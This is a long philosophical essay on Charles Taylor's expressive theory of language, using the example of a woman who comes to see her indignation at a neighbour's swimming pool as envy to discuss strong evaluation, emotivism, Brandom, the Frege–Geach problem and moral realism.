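In Herder's main examples, a word is right if it describes something correctly. Taylor extends the idea to words that are right because they evoke a mood, recreate a scene or express an emotion. Forster agrees that this is consistent, but thinks description remains the standard case. He adds that this may be all a defender of the designative theory needs.

Herder thought the earliest names carried traces of people's feelings as well as describing things. He says people loved or hated whatever seemed to act for or against them, so a roaring storm was an enemy and a gentle wind was a friend. However, this means people had the feelings before they had the names, as Hobbes would have expected.

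Apologies are better evidence for Taylor. "I regret any inconvenience" can be the wrong thing to say to a friend you have badly hurt, even if it is true. An apology also isn't right just because it works, since a manipulative one may win forgiveness. A manipulative apology may be wrong because it misreports the speaker's feelings, but that doesn't explain why a sincere apology can be too cold. So some words seem to be intrinsically right for reasons other than accurate description. Those reasons are harder to identify. Anyone can check whether "triangle" is the right word by counting sides, but a woman who decides that she feels "indignation" and not just "anger" has nothing so definite to point to, and Taylor needs to explain what makes her choice of word right.

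## How can putting a concern into words change the concern?

Taylor thinks a woman who calls her feeling "indignation" can be right or wrong, because feelings like this are about something. Her feeling is about a situation that matters to her, and the word specifies how it matters. He also thinks that once she accepts the word, she no longer feels quite the same.

A critic raised against Taylor the example of a person who feels indignation at the rich and comes to see that much of it is envy, and Taylor then used the example in his own defence. Suppose her rich neighbour has put in a swimming pool while the roof of the local school leaks. She often talks about this, and as far as she knows, the injustice angers her. Then the neighbour's business nearly fails and she is delighted, although this does nothing for the school. She also notices that billionaires she will never meet hardly bother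 her. She then admits to herself that she is envious.

### What she sees in the swimming pool

Taylor (1971), in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, starts from the ordinary idea that a situation has a meaning for someone, which he calls experiential meaning. It is always for someone and of something, and it depends on contrasts with other meanings. In his example, a subordinate's behaviour towards a superior may seem respectful, cringing, ironical or insolent. When people learn to notice irony, "respectful" covers less than before. None of these contrasts would be available in a society where nobody had power over anybody else.

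Words for feelings, situations and goals are explained in terms of one another. To explain shame, Taylor says, you have to mention humiliating situations and the wish to hide. But hiding out of shame is different from hiding from an armed pursuer, and to explain the difference you have to mention shame again. People learn to understand feelings, situations and goals together, as they grow up among others who blame, admire and encourage one another.

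A woman upset by her neighbour's pool might call her feeling indignation or envy. If she is indignant, she sees the pool as a wrong and wants somebody to put it right. If she is envious, she sees it as a good thing that she lacks, and she wants to have one herself or to see him lose his. Changing the name of her feeling therefore also changes her description of the pool and of what she wants. By contrast, when a doctor tells her that the ankle she thought was sprained is broken, the new word doesn't change the bone.

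In *Self-interpreting animals* (Taylor, online edition 2012), an essay from his 1985 collection, Taylor argues that a feeling involves a sense that a situation matters in a particular way. Some ways of mattering, which he calls "subject-referring imports", exist only for someone who cares what kind of person she is. A falling rock can endanger any animal, but only someone who minds how she stands with other people can feel humiliated. According to *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals*, he thinks people can articulate these imports but cannot measure them. He argues that the words in which people come to understand feelings like humiliation help to make those feelings what they are.

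### Ice cream and a drowning child

The woman with the rich neighbour also thinks less of her feeling once she calls it envy. This is an example of what Taylor calls strong evaluation, which means judging one's own desires as higher or lower, worthy or unworthy, and not merely as stronger or weaker. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, traces the term to a 1976 paper that Taylor later revised as "What is Human Agency?". Taylor was building on the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who had pointed out that people have desires about their desires. Someone can want a drink and also wish she didn't.

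Meijer illustrates Taylor's addition with a day at the beach. A person choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream only has to work out which she feels like, which Taylor calls weak evaluation. If she sees a child drowning, she will think it more worthy to save the child than to finish the ice cream, however good it is. She could later stop liking vanilla without a second thought, but if she stopped caring whether people drowned, she could not dismiss that as a change of taste.

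Taylor thinks nobody can live a full human life without strong evaluation. He argues that even the classical utilitarians, who tried to build ethics out of ordinary desires without ranking any of them as higher, treated sympathy as something people ought to feel. People can also strongly evaluate things other than desires, including their emotions, motives and styles of life.

Strong evaluation helps explain why the word "envy" affects the woman so much. She had been rather proud of her indignation because it seemed to show that she cared about other people. But she considers envy petty, so once she accepts the word, she stops being proud of her anger and may stop looking for occasions to feel it.

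It is less clear that strong evaluation requires language. Taylor describes it with contrasts such as noble and base, or profound and superficial, and many of these are hard to imagine drawing without words. But a designative theorist could say that the woman first recoils from her feeling and only then calls it petty, as Hobbes would have expected. The concept of strong evaluation does not rule this out, so Taylor must also claim that the woman could not recoil in quite this way without the contrast between envy and indignation, and without words to keep the two apart.

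In *Sources of the Self* (1989), as Meijer points out, Taylor says that the standards people use in strong evaluation are independent of their own desires, inclinations and choices. This need not conflict with the expressive theory's claim that words help to make those standards, because a standard can be independent of what any one speaker wants and still depend on language, as the rules of grammar do. Taylor's account of feelings leaves open whether a standard could also be independent of everything people say, which is a question about moral realism.

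### Two simple accounts that Taylor rejects

Taylor considers two simple accounts of how words relate to feelings. According to one, words just describe feelings that people would have anyway. He objects that people who acquire a more sophisticated vocabulary of emotions often come to have a more sophisticated emotional life. For example, a powerful novel may give a reader a picture of an emotion she had never been aware of. He thinks we can't draw a neat line between her getting better at identifying emotions and her becoming able to feel new ones.

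This is not a strong argument by itself. People with subtle feelings may be the ones who look for subtle words, and a novel might draw a reader's attention to something she had felt for years. If there really is no neat line between feelings and descriptions of them, it is hard for a designative theorist to show that only the reader's descriptions have improved, and also hard for Taylor to show that the reader's feelings have changed.

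The other account is that a concern becomes whatever a person thinks it is. Taylor rejects this because people cannot adopt just any description of themselves, and others may rightly judge some of the descriptions they do adopt to be insincere or wrong-headed. If the woman could turn her envy into indignation by calling it indignation, she would already have done so, and she would have had nothing to find out.

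Taylor's view draws on each of these. People try to see their feelings clearly, which suggests that there is something to see. But a person who succeeds has changed morally, and in Taylor's words this "changes the object known". He concludes that a human being is a "self-interpreting animal", because how people understand their situation is part of the life they are trying to understand.

Taylor thinks mistaken descriptions also affect what a person feels. While the woman calls her envy indignation, she feels she is in the right, brings up the swimming pool at dinner and despises friends who don't seem to mind. Her envy is self-righteous, which it would not be if she knew what it was. The wrong word has affected the envy itself, as well as her beliefs about it, without turning it into indignation. This is probably his best reply to the objection that if words help to make feelings, nobody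 could misdescribe her own.

Saying a word isn't enough to change how the woman feels; she has to believe it describes her. A friend may have thought for years that she was envious, with no effect on her feelings. She could even say "I suppose I'm just jealous" as a joke and carry on as before. Taylor concludes that explanations in the social sciences can change the behaviour they explain. If an observer explains people's behaviour more clearly than they understand it themselves, and they accept the explanation, they will behave differently. A sociologist might be right to explain the woman's politics as envy, but the explanation might stop being true of her once she read and accepted it.

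### How she could be wrong

"Envy" is the right word if it makes the most sense of what the woman notices, wants and does. It explains why she was delighted when the business nearly failed and why distant billionaires don't bother her. But both facts could have other explanations. Perhaps the neighbour had cheated his customers, and she was glad to see him suffer for it. Perhaps she ignores billionaires because she knows so little about how they live.

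Taylor accepts that people can defend one interpretation only by appealing to others. If someone doesn't see why her delight was suspicious, you can point to her silence about the billionaires, but he may not see why that matters either, and eventually you will have nothing more to point to. Taylor raises the same difficulty about riots. People may riot to get a hearing, to redress a humiliation, out of blind anger, or because rioting restores their sense of dignity. An observer could record everything the rioters did and still not know which of these reasons they had.

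The standard for "envy" is therefore much less definite than the standard for "triangle", but it still rules out many descriptions. If the woman said she really felt concern for the neighbour's safety in the water, hardly anything she had done would make sense. But two sensible people could know all the facts and still disagree about how much of her feeling was envy, and there may be no exact answer.

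### Demmerling's objection

The philosopher Christoph Demmerling used the envy case to object that the woman felt some emotion before she put it into words. She was already angry about the pool, and if she is right that much of her anger was envy, it was envy before she said so. She might well tell a friend that she had been envious all along.

Taylor replied that this case differs from learning the names of emotions. When someone learns the words "pride" and "shame", he said, the designative theory gives the right account, because the words name something the person already feels. The envy case follows a constitutive logic, because the woman's experience changes when she realises that her indignation is largely envy.

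In his reply, Taylor concedes a surprising amount by treating "shame" as a label, because in 1971 he had argued that nobody could understand shame without understanding a whole way of blaming and esteeming people. The two claims are compatible if a child can take part in blaming and esteeming before she learns the word. For example, she might hide behind the sofa after breaking a vase, and somebody might later tell her that she was ashamed. But then language in the narrow sense contributed less to her shame than the way her family treated her.

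The reply also leaves a gap, because a realisation can alter an experience without helping to constitute it. A letter from the bank, for instance, can alter someone's experience of breakfast. Demmerling could agree that the woman felt different after using the word and still hold that the word was only a label that happened to affect her when she read it.

### Four readings of the same evening

People who say that words change feelings may mean different things. Colombetti (2009), in *What language does to feelings*, notes that language can report a feeling, constitute it, clarify it, enhance it or bring on a new one. Four claims about the envy case are easy to confuse. We can separate them by asking what would have been true if the woman had never put her feeling into words.

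| What the word "envy" did | If the word had never come to her | Could a designative theorist agree? |
|---|---|---|
| It caused a change: her anger began to fade | She would probably have stayed angry, unless something else had calmed her | Yes |
| It revealed a fact: she found out that she was envious | She would have been just as envious without knowing it | Yes |
| It sorted the feeling: she saw that it was the same kind of thing as her old grudge against her sister | She would have had both feelings without connecting them | Yes |
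| It became part of the feeling: what she has now is envy that she recognises as envy | The feeling she has now would not exist, though an earlier one would | Only if she could have recognised it without words |

A designative theorist can easily accept that words have causal effects. Hobbes knew that a speech could make a crowd angry. But words are only one possible cause of a change in feeling. If the woman had won the lottery and built her own pool, her anger might have faded just as quickly.

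The theory can also accommodate the claim that the word revealed a fact. On this reading, the woman was already envious before she called her feeling envy, which explains why she says she was envious all along. Taylor needs some version of this reading too, because he thinks she could have named the feeling wrongly.

Sorting is closer to what Locke said about the name "murder". Her anger about the pool and her grudge against her sister may have felt different, and without the word she might never have compared them. But on Locke's account she would be grouping feelings she already had, so the sorting would change her idea of her feelings and not the feelings themselves.

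Taylor's view requires that her new understanding became part of what she feels. One argument for this is that she is now ashamed of her envy, and she could not be ashamed of it without recognising it in some way. The lottery could have ended her anger, but it could have made her ashamed of her envy only by leading her to the same realisation. The realisation is therefore not just one of several possible causes of her shame.

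But the designative theorist can plausibly reply that the woman now has two feelings, the old envy and a new shame about it. Similarly, someone who is afraid of her own illness has both an illness and a fear, and the fear is not part of the illness. On this view, the word revealed the envy and then caused the shame, and the expressive theory adds nothing to the explanation.

This answer works better for some parts of her feeling than for others. The pang she gets when she hears splashing next door may be exactly the same as it was last summer, with shame added. But her feeling also included her conviction that she was in the right and the satisfaction she took in talking about it, and these cannot stay the same after her realisation. If these were part of the feeling, she doesn't have the old feeling with something added. Taylor's claim seems right about this much, and about other feelings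 to the extent that they consist in how a person sees her situation.

Even then, a thought rather than a word may have changed her feeling. She might have caught sight of herself in the mirror, smiling at the news about the business, and felt found out without saying anything to herself. Taylor could reply that articulation includes more than words, or that this moment would have meant little to someone without the language to tell envy from justice. The first reply is no longer only about language. The second helps him more, but it is a claim about what people without certain words can feel, and imagined examples can't settle that, though experiments on speakers might.

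The question of what would have happened without the words is also ambiguous. The woman knew the word "envy" but for a long time did not apply it to herself. Someone whose language had no such word could not make this mistake, or correct it, in the same way. She might still want the pool and be glad when its owner had bad luck. Whether she would be envious depends partly on whether we take envy to include some sense that it is a bad way to feel.

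### An apology, a feeling and a principle

Smith says that expressing something can mean bringing about something new. He compares this to what happens when a coach finally tells a skilled player to forget her instructions and express herself. She has practised for years, but she had not planned what she then does on the field. Smith takes three kinds of example from Taylor: apologies, newly named emotions and moral standards. All three could occur in the woman's story, but they do not support the expressive theory equally well.

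The clearest case is a relation between people. Suppose a woman was rude to her neighbour at a party and now goes next door to say sorry. If he accepts, her apology is part of how they made up, much as the registrar's words are part of a wedding. Without it they might have become polite again, but he would not have forgiven her in response to an apology. She could have left a cake on the doorstep instead, but he would probably take it as an apology only because they both already know what apologising is. Smith adds that Taylor would say something similar about moral judgements, since telling someone that he has done wrong also sets up a relation between speaker and hearer.

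The woman's envy is an example of a newly named emotion, and the argument about such emotions is more evenly balanced. But even if words helped to constitute her new feeling, they did not help to make a value here, because the standard she judged the feeling by did not change. She thought envy was worse than indignation before she applied either word to herself, and she still thinks so.

Moral standards are therefore the most important case for the question of whether words make values. Smith says only that the power of these standards to move people depends on how someone has worded them. A designative theorist could accept that, because a good slogan might move people to act on something they already believed.

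A stronger claim, that words help to settle what a person values, is sometimes true. Suppose that with the envy out of the way, the woman is still uneasy about how little the neighbour pays his cleaners. She hears someone say that nobody who works full time should be poor, and it strikes her as exactly right. She might instead have heard that nobody should be poor, a different principle that also covers people who cannot work. Her unease could have led her to either one. If nothing she felt beforehand favoured one over the other, the sentence she happened to hear helped to settle what she now values.

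If she later remembers a cousin who is too ill to work, she may decide that the first principle was never quite what she meant. That would suggest her unease already had some content that the first sentence didn't capture. Taylor's remark that discovery and invention go together fits this case fairly well, because her earlier concern ruled out some principles but need not have picked out exactly one.

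### Bargaining and the heavens

Forster contrasts democracy, which language may help to constitute, with the solar system, which people at most need language to think about. This contrast is also relevant to feelings.

Taylor had drawn much the same contrast in 1971. In a traditional Japanese village, as Taylor understood it, people valued unanimous decisions very highly. They discussed their differences, but if they had split into two sides that each tried to get the best terms for itself, the agreement on which village life rested would have broken down. They did not have our kind of bargaining, which requires people to see themselves as separate parties who are free to make an agreement or walk away. Taylor says it would be misleading to describe them as lacking our words for bargaining. That description would suit Newtonian mechanics, whose words they might also have lacked, because they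 lived under the same heavens as everyone else.

He doesn't claim that every such practice needs its own word. People may distinguish public from private occasions by speaking more formally in one than in the other, even if they have no names for the difference. But he thinks something in their language has to mark it. Democracy is similar in that a cross on a piece of paper counts as a vote only among people who have some idea of voting.

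Feelings fall somewhere between bargaining and the solar system in how much they depend on thought. To be envious, the woman has to think that her neighbour has something good that she lacks, and this thought is part of her envy. If Herder and Davidson were right that thought depends on language, envy would depend on language too, even in someone who never realises that she is envious. Forster's broader thesis may therefore matter more to Taylor's argument about feelings than Taylor's brief treatment of it suggests. The thesis also implies that children cannot feel envy before they have language, though many parents would say that a one-year-old can envy another child's toy.

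However, this would make envy depend on language in general. It would not show that the woman's envy depended on her calling it "envy". Her thought that the neighbour has a pool and she doesn't is different from her thought that she is envious, which came much later. The dispute between Demmerling and Taylor is about the second thought.

Taylor's discussion of bargaining also contains a better example than the envy case of a value that depends on words. He mentions negotiating in good faith, which means negotiating with a real intention of reaching agreement. People value good faith in a negotiator and blame those who lack it. In the village as he describes it, nobody could show or fail to show such good faith, because there were no negotiations of this kind. If this kind of negotiation depends on language, then good faith as a value does too.

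A designative theorist would probably reply that good faith is only honesty in a new setting, and that the villagers valued honesty as much as anyone. This is partly right, since a person who already disliked deceit would quickly see what was wrong with a sham negotiation. But a negotiator can't work out what she owes the other side from honesty alone. She can conceal the highest price she would pay and still be acting in good faith, but she is not acting in good faith if she never means to settle, even if she says nothing false. To tell these cases apart, she has to understand bargaining.

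## When a value word expresses something, what does it express?

A buyer who accuses a seller of bad faith classifies his tactics and also expresses something. Three doctrines called "expressivism" disagree about what she expresses. Ethical expressivists think it is an attitude or a plan, which she could have had without the sentence. The American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks it is a commitment that was already implicit in how people negotiate. Taylor thinks it is something that must be expressed to exist, or at least to be seen clearly.

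### Exclamation marks and a desert

The earliest ethical expressivists were the emotivists. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that moral words add nothing to the factual content of a sentence. Someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the thief stole it. The word "wrongly" shows how the speaker feels, as a tone of horror or special exclamation marks would.

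Ayer distinguished showing a feeling from reporting one. A guest can express boredom by his tone and gestures while talking about the weather. If he says "I am bored", he also makes a statement, which is false if he isn't. Ayer thought that "Stealing is wrong" is like the tone rather than the statement, so it can't be true or false. It follows that two people who disagree about whether thrift is a virtue don't contradict each other. Ayer accepted this, and said that what look like disputes about values are really disputes about facts, such as someone's motives or the effects of an action. He thought that if people with different values agree on all the facts, they have nothing left to argue about and resort to abuse.

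The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), argued that people can really disagree about values even when they agree on the facts. Two friends may know everything about tonight's film and tonight's concert, yet one prefers the film and the other the concert, and each may try to change the other's mind. Stevenson thought moral disagreements were often like this, and that people use ethical words mainly "to create an influence". A mother who tells her children "We all like to be neat" hopes to make them like neatness, rather than to report that they do. Older theories held that "good" describes what people like. Stevenson compared the difference between those theories and his own to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it.

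He also explained why some words are better than others at influencing people. Words acquire a tendency to arouse feelings through the history of their use, and he called this tendency emotive meaning. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same woman, but she is more likely to take offence at the first, even if the speaker meant no harm.

In Ayer's theory, as in Locke's, the inner state comes before the word. Stevenson's theory fits this pattern less well because he thought a moving speech could create a sympathy for the poor that the listener had never felt, and that people's personalities grow in this way. So he believed that words help to produce values, but only as causes, in the way a word might make an envious woman's anger fade. The listener could have acquired the same sympathy by visiting a slum, and one can say what the sympathy is without mentioning the speech.

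### Taylor's two objections to emotivism

According to Smith, one of Taylor's two main objections to emotivism is that emotivists judge moral language only by its results. If the purpose of calling something wrong is to make other people disapprove of it, the word succeeds when they do, much as a rat succeeds when it chooses the door with the cheese behind it. Stevenson himself gives the example of a munitions maker who declares that war is a good thing, and who, if he convinces his audience, has used "good" as effectively as any pacifist could.

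Stevenson wasn't embarrassed by this. He said he was describing how people use the word, not recommending a use, and that he would gladly help to condemn the munitions maker on another occasion. This is a fair answer to the charge that he approved of propaganda. He could also distinguish persuading people with facts from persuading them with enthusiasm. But he could not distinguish a man who feels sympathy for the poor because someone has stirred it up from a man who has realised that the poor deserve sympathy. Taylor thinks the two men differ, and that the second has got something right.

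Smith considers Taylor's other objection more fundamental. Emotivists assume that the world consists of value-free facts, which the natural sciences describe, and that people project their feelings onto them. Taylor rejects this picture in *Sources of the Self*, arguing that nobody can deliberate or make sense of her life without terms such as "courage" and "dignity", and that terms people cannot do without in living have as good a claim to describe reality as the terms of physics.

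An emotivist could agree that people need these words, since people who live together need to influence one another. So our need for the words doesn't show that they describe anything. Stevenson also challenged anyone who believed that moral judgements reveal a special kind of truth, saying that he didn't understand what this truth was supposed to be about. As a realist, Taylor needs to answer this challenge.

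### Taking turns to pay

Brandom agrees with Taylor that philosophers should explain meaning by starting from expression rather than representation, but he gives a different account of expression. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he says that Herder's tradition began with the way an inner feeling comes out in a gesture. He thinks that in more complex cases, expressing something means making explicit what was implicit. People turn something they could previously only do into something they can say.

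Suppose some friends take turns paying for dinner, and get annoyed with anyone who slips away before the bill comes. One of them says that everybody should pay a fair share. She is putting their existing practice into a form that people can question, defend and draw conclusions from. She isn't proposing a new rule, and she need not be venting a feeling. Someone can now ask whether it is fair to charge a friend who has just lost his job. For Brandom, understanding a concept such as "fair" means knowing what would justify applying it, what else follows if it applies, and what would rule it out.

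He explains the word "should" in a similar way. A bank clerk might think, "I'm going to work, so I'll wear a tie." If the clerk says that bank employees should wear ties, he makes explicit that he considers this good reasoning. His statement neither describes a special moral fact nor vents a feeling.

Brandom also denies that what people express is always complete beforehand. He says that in the more interesting cases, people can specify what is implicit only in terms of the possibility of making it explicit. This is close to Taylor's view. Smith describes the remaining difference as one of emphasis, because Brandom focuses mainly on expression as something people do and Taylor on what it brings about. In the dinner example, if the friends have always earned about the same, everything they have done fits both the principle that all should pay equally and the principle that all should pay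 what they can afford. When one of them loses his job, they may find that their practice didn't commit them to either. Whichever principle they then put into words and accept will be partly new, as Taylor would expect.

### If lying is wrong

Ethical expressivists face a well-known difficulty with arguments such as this one:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
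3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Anyone who accepts the first two sentences has to accept the third. An emotivist says that the speaker of the first sentence voices disapproval of lying. The speaker of the second doesn't, because it says only what follows if lying is wrong, and a man who sees nothing wrong with lying could accept that. So if the meaning of "lying is wrong" consists in voicing disapproval, the words change meaning between the first sentence and the second. The argument would then fail in the same way as "He went to the bank; if he went to the bank, he got his feet wet; so he got his feet wet", where "bank" first means a place that lends money and then the side of a river.

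This is the Frege–Geach problem. Peter Geach raised it, drawing on Frege's observation that a sentence can express the same thought whether or not anyone is asserting it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege–Geach problem* (2012) explains that the problem threatens a family of theories, including prescriptivism, which likens moral judgements to commands.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare, a prescriptivist, pointed out that commands have a logic too. Someone who is told "If it is raining, take an umbrella", and sees that it is raining, can work out what to do. This shows that sentences don't have to be true or false to be used in reasoning. But the problem arises because "lying is wrong", unlike a command, can come directly after "if".

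Simon Blackburn tried to find an attitude that the whole conditional could express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* discusses his proposal, on which a person who accepts that if lying is wrong, getting one's brother to lie is wrong approves of letting disapproval of the first lead to disapproval of the second. If she disapproves of lying but doesn't mind getting her brother to lie, her attitudes clash, and Blackburn says that she has a "fractured sensibility". The proposal is part of a larger programme he calls quasi-realism, which, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, aims to explain everything that makes moral talk look like description without supposing that it describes anything.

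Critics reply that having clashing attitudes is not the same as contradicting oneself. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is very odd to say, but it could be true. Accepting the first two sentences but rejecting the third seems to be a worse mistake, and Blackburn has to explain why.

Negation is also harder for expressivists than it looks. Suppose a man called Fred has views about lying, and that thinking something wrong is just disapproving of it:

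| Fred's state of mind | The same state in terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| He doesn't believe that lying is wrong | He doesn't disapprove of lying |
| He believes that not lying is wrong | He disapproves of not lying |
| He believes that lying is not wrong | ? |

Fred might never have thought about lying, and so not disapprove of it. That is different from having decided that lying is all right, and the theory has no attitude to match that decision. An expressivist can add one, such as tolerance, but then has to explain why nobody can consistently tolerate lying and disapprove of it. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons treat such conflicts as basic facts about the attitudes. Their critics answer that the theory was supposed to explain them.

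Allan Gibbard's version is more systematic. He thinks moral judgements are partly plans, and he imagines people who have made up their minds about every fact and about what to do in every possible situation. Each judgement, factual or moral, is compatible with some of these complete states of mind and incompatible with the rest. An argument is valid if every complete state compatible with the premises is also compatible with the conclusion. The argument about the little brother is valid by this test, as it should be. Gibbard's account also distinguishes Fred's indecision from a settled view that lying is permissible, although Gibbard has to assume that ruling out an option conflicts with permitting it.

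Some other philosophers say that calling a sentence true is just a way of affirming it, so "Lying is wrong" can be true in the only sense that matters if it is grammatical and people know when to use it. James Dreier invented the word "hiyo" to show that these two conditions are not enough. In his example, people first say "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention, and later say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence meets both conditions, but Dreier doubts that anyone would know what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means.

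Hybrid theories hold that moral sentences describe as well as express. On one version, when a woman who disapproves of exactly those actions that cause needless suffering calls an action "wrong", she says that it causes needless suffering and also voices her disapproval. The description stays the same after "if", so the argument about the little brother is valid. But a man who disapproves of different things will mean something else by "wrong", so when the two argue, they may be talking about different properties. Locke thought many disputes about honour were like that, but this is a poor account of disputes between people who take themselves to disagree about how to act.

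### Does Taylor have the same problem?

Taylor avoids this form of the problem because he thinks moral judgements can be correct or incorrect about something other than the speaker's attitudes. "Lying is wrong" can therefore mean the same in both premises. Brandom avoids it too, because he explains a sentence's meaning by its role in reasoning, including what it contributes to sentences with "if".

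But the argument does limit what Taylor can mean by saying that expressions constitute what they express. A woman who isn't sure about her feelings could say, "If this is envy, I owe him an apology." She understands the word "envy", although she hasn't accepted that she is envious and her feeling hasn't changed. Nor has she apologised by using the word "apology". So the meaning of such words can't just be the change they make when someone sincerely applies them. Taylor has to distinguish what a sentence means from what a person brings about by using it. His claim that words help to make feelings and relationships is then about having certain words in a language, and about what happens when people accept certain descriptions. It isn't a complete theory of what the words mean. For that, he may need something like the truth-based account that he thinks works for only part of language.

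### Could a symphony lie?

Philosophers of language already distinguish what someone says from what she does in saying it, such as promising, warning or apologising. Davis (1988), in *Charles Taylor On Expression and Subject-Related Properties*, proposed that Taylor's account of expression should be part of the theory of these speech acts. He cites John Searle, who held that people express a belief when they assert something, an intention when they promise and regret when they apologise, whether or not they are sincere. Davis didn't think this contradicted Taylor, who describes language as a range of activities.

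The proposal helps to explain insincerity. A speech-act theorist can say that a liar expresses a belief she doesn't have. Taylor counts faces, paintings and music as expressive along with speech. Davis points out that people can lie with words and mislead with their faces, but asks how a symphony could lie. Taylor also says that an expression makes a feeling manifest, which is harder to apply to a false apology because there is no regret to make manifest.

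Speech-act theory also suits Taylor's examples of relationships. A registrar pronouncing a couple married is a standard case of doing something by saying it. The theory suits his examples of emotions less well. Searle thinks an apology expresses regret, but it seems the speaker could have felt that regret before she said anything, and the theory doesn't imply that she feels it differently after finding the right word. Wesche (2018), in *The Linguistic Capacity of Performative Speech*, tries to connect the two by arguing that language opens people to reasons because it enables them to criticise their own self-deception. That would apply to a woman who passes off her envy as indignation, although a designative theorist could say that her self-criticism only reveals the envy she already felt.

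Taylor holds that there can be no objective science of expression because expression is a "subject-related" property, one that things have only in relation to beings who experience them. Davis also argues that this reasoning is defective, so such a science may be possible. In his *Reply to de Sousa and Davis* (1988), Taylor says that his critics have the issue "almost right" but that some small amendments will make a big difference. He refers to an essay by John McDowell that compares values with colours, which offers one possible answer to Stevenson's question about what moral truths could be about. An object's colour depends on how it looks to creatures who can see, but people can still be wrong about what colour it is. McDowell thinks that values likewise depend on human responses without being whatever anyone feels them to be. He adds that a value deserves the response it causes, whereas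 a colour only causes one.

### A screen in front of the world

If values also depend on the words people have, they may seem more like inventions than colours do. Demmerling objected that Taylor can't consistently hold both that language shapes experience and that realism is true. Moral realism is the view that some moral judgements are correct whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If people always experience the world as their language has shaped it, they seem to have nothing else to check their moral judgements against. Speakers of two languages might then each have their own moral world, as Lafont feared Humboldt's theory implied.

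Taylor replied that language does shape experience, and that he denies only that it is a screen people cannot get behind. He and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticise this idea at length in *Retrieving Realism* (2015). They reject the view that the mind reaches the world only through something inside itself, such as ideas or sentences, and then has to wonder whether these match what is outside.

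Walker's distinction between direct and unmediated knowledge supports this reply. He says that people can know something directly even when their knowledge is mediated, as they know a friend's personality through her laugh. Words can mediate knowledge in the same way. Someone who knows no plant names may see a hedge as a mass of green. After a botany course, she sees hawthorn, blackthorn and dog rose. Her new vocabulary has shaped her experience and helped her see more of the hedge.

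This is a good reply to the claim that language cuts people off from reality. But the hawthorn was growing in the hedge before she learned its name, and Taylor thinks some values were not there in this way before people had words for them. Saying that language isn't a screen doesn't help to decide whether such values are inventions, because people can have direct access to things they invented, as chess players do to the rules of chess.

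### Was it wrong before there was a word for it?

Imagine a town where people enjoy watching dogs attack a chained bear, and where nobody has a word for cruelty. A moral realist will say this is wrong even if everyone in the town approves. Blackburn can say so too, and will add that he is expressing a disapproval that doesn't depend on what the townspeople think. Taylor should agree, since he rejects the view that people merely project values onto the world. But if words help to make values, he needs to explain what makes the attack wrong in a town without a word for cruelty.

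He could say that language helps to make people's concern about cruelty, but not the wrongness of cruelty. What people value would then depend on words, but the bear's suffering would be a reason to stop the dogs in any case. Or he could follow McDowell and say that baiting the bear already deserves horror, just as grass that nobody has seen is already green. Both answers are plausible and protect his realism. But either way he concedes that what is bad about cruelty was there before the word, which then draws people's attention to it.

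Good faith in negotiation is different, because it depends on a practice that language may have helped to make. Still, a seller who never means to settle is negotiating in bad faith even if he and all his colleagues think otherwise. This is realism, but of a modest kind, because the standard would not exist if people had never bargained.

Taylor's two commitments limit each other for any particular value, because the more independent the value is of human beings, the less words can do beyond revealing it. He doesn't say in general how much of each value depends on human beings and how much doesn't. Smith reports that Taylor leaves open whether the standards that expressions must meet come from human beings or from something beyond them, whereas Brandom thinks they come only from the participants in a practice. The philosopher Paolo Costa, in *The Language Animal: A Long Trajectory* (2018),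 lists a related question among those that *Sources of the Self* left unresolved, namely whether a robust moral realism is compatible with that book's historical account of how modern self-understanding developed.

*Sources of the Self* does suggest a way to compare moral outlooks without stepping outside all of them. Taylor argues there that people can show a change of view was an improvement if the new view explains what was mistaken or confused in the old one. The woman who admits her envy can explain why she used to call it indignation. If the townspeople come to think bear-baiting is cruel, they can say they had been ignoring the bear's pain.

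This works less well when each side can explain the other's mistake. Someone brought up to value honour may think that people who talk about equal dignity have forgotten what they owe to the brave. Someone who believes in equal dignity may think that the code of honour ignored everybody without rank. Each can say that a person who adopts his view has noticed something, and that a person who abandons it has lost sight of it. Taylor's reply to Demmerling implies that their languages don't prevent them from understanding each other, but it doesn't imply that either of them is right.

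## Are value words more expressive than other words?

Taylor thinks value words differ from colour words because someone who grew up without a value word, such as "honour", has to learn a way of life before he can use it properly. If a woman's language has no word for turquoise, you can show her a turquoise tile and she will soon know what you mean. But you could not explain *kallos*, a word in Aristotle's Greek, by pointing. Dictionaries translate it as "beauty", but the Greeks used it and related words for fine actions as well as handsome faces. Aristotle thought that a brave man faces death because it is fine to do so. If you pointed at a statue and then at a soldier holding his place in the line, she would probably not see what they had in common. She would have to find out what the Greeks admired and what made them ashamed.

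### Pointing at the sun

Taylor defends this asymmetry near the end of *The Language Animal*, where he discusses the theory that speakers of different languages have different views of the world. As Forster summarises the chapter in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Taylor doubts that the theory holds for everyday description, because nature leads people everywhere to much the same concepts. He accepts that languages may contain different ideas of time, but thinks this matters little because our own ideas are clearly better than the alternatives. He thinks the theory applies mainly to "human meanings". A review in the Newsletter of Phenomenology lists music, morality and political community among these.

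Forster objects that nature could lead everybody to the same concept of a dog even if nobody could have that concept without language. Similarly, gravity limits the houses that builders can build, but the builders still have to build them.

His example of "Helios" and "sun" is also an objection to the asymmetry. A visitor to ancient Athens who saw someone point at the sky could have learned what "Helios" referred to, but not that the Greeks thought of it as a person. Pointing can also fail to teach what a colour word means. A turquoise tile doesn't show where turquoise stops and blue begins, and Forster notes that two colour words can share their best examples but cover different ranges. He also rejects the best-known evidence that all peoples have similar colour concepts.

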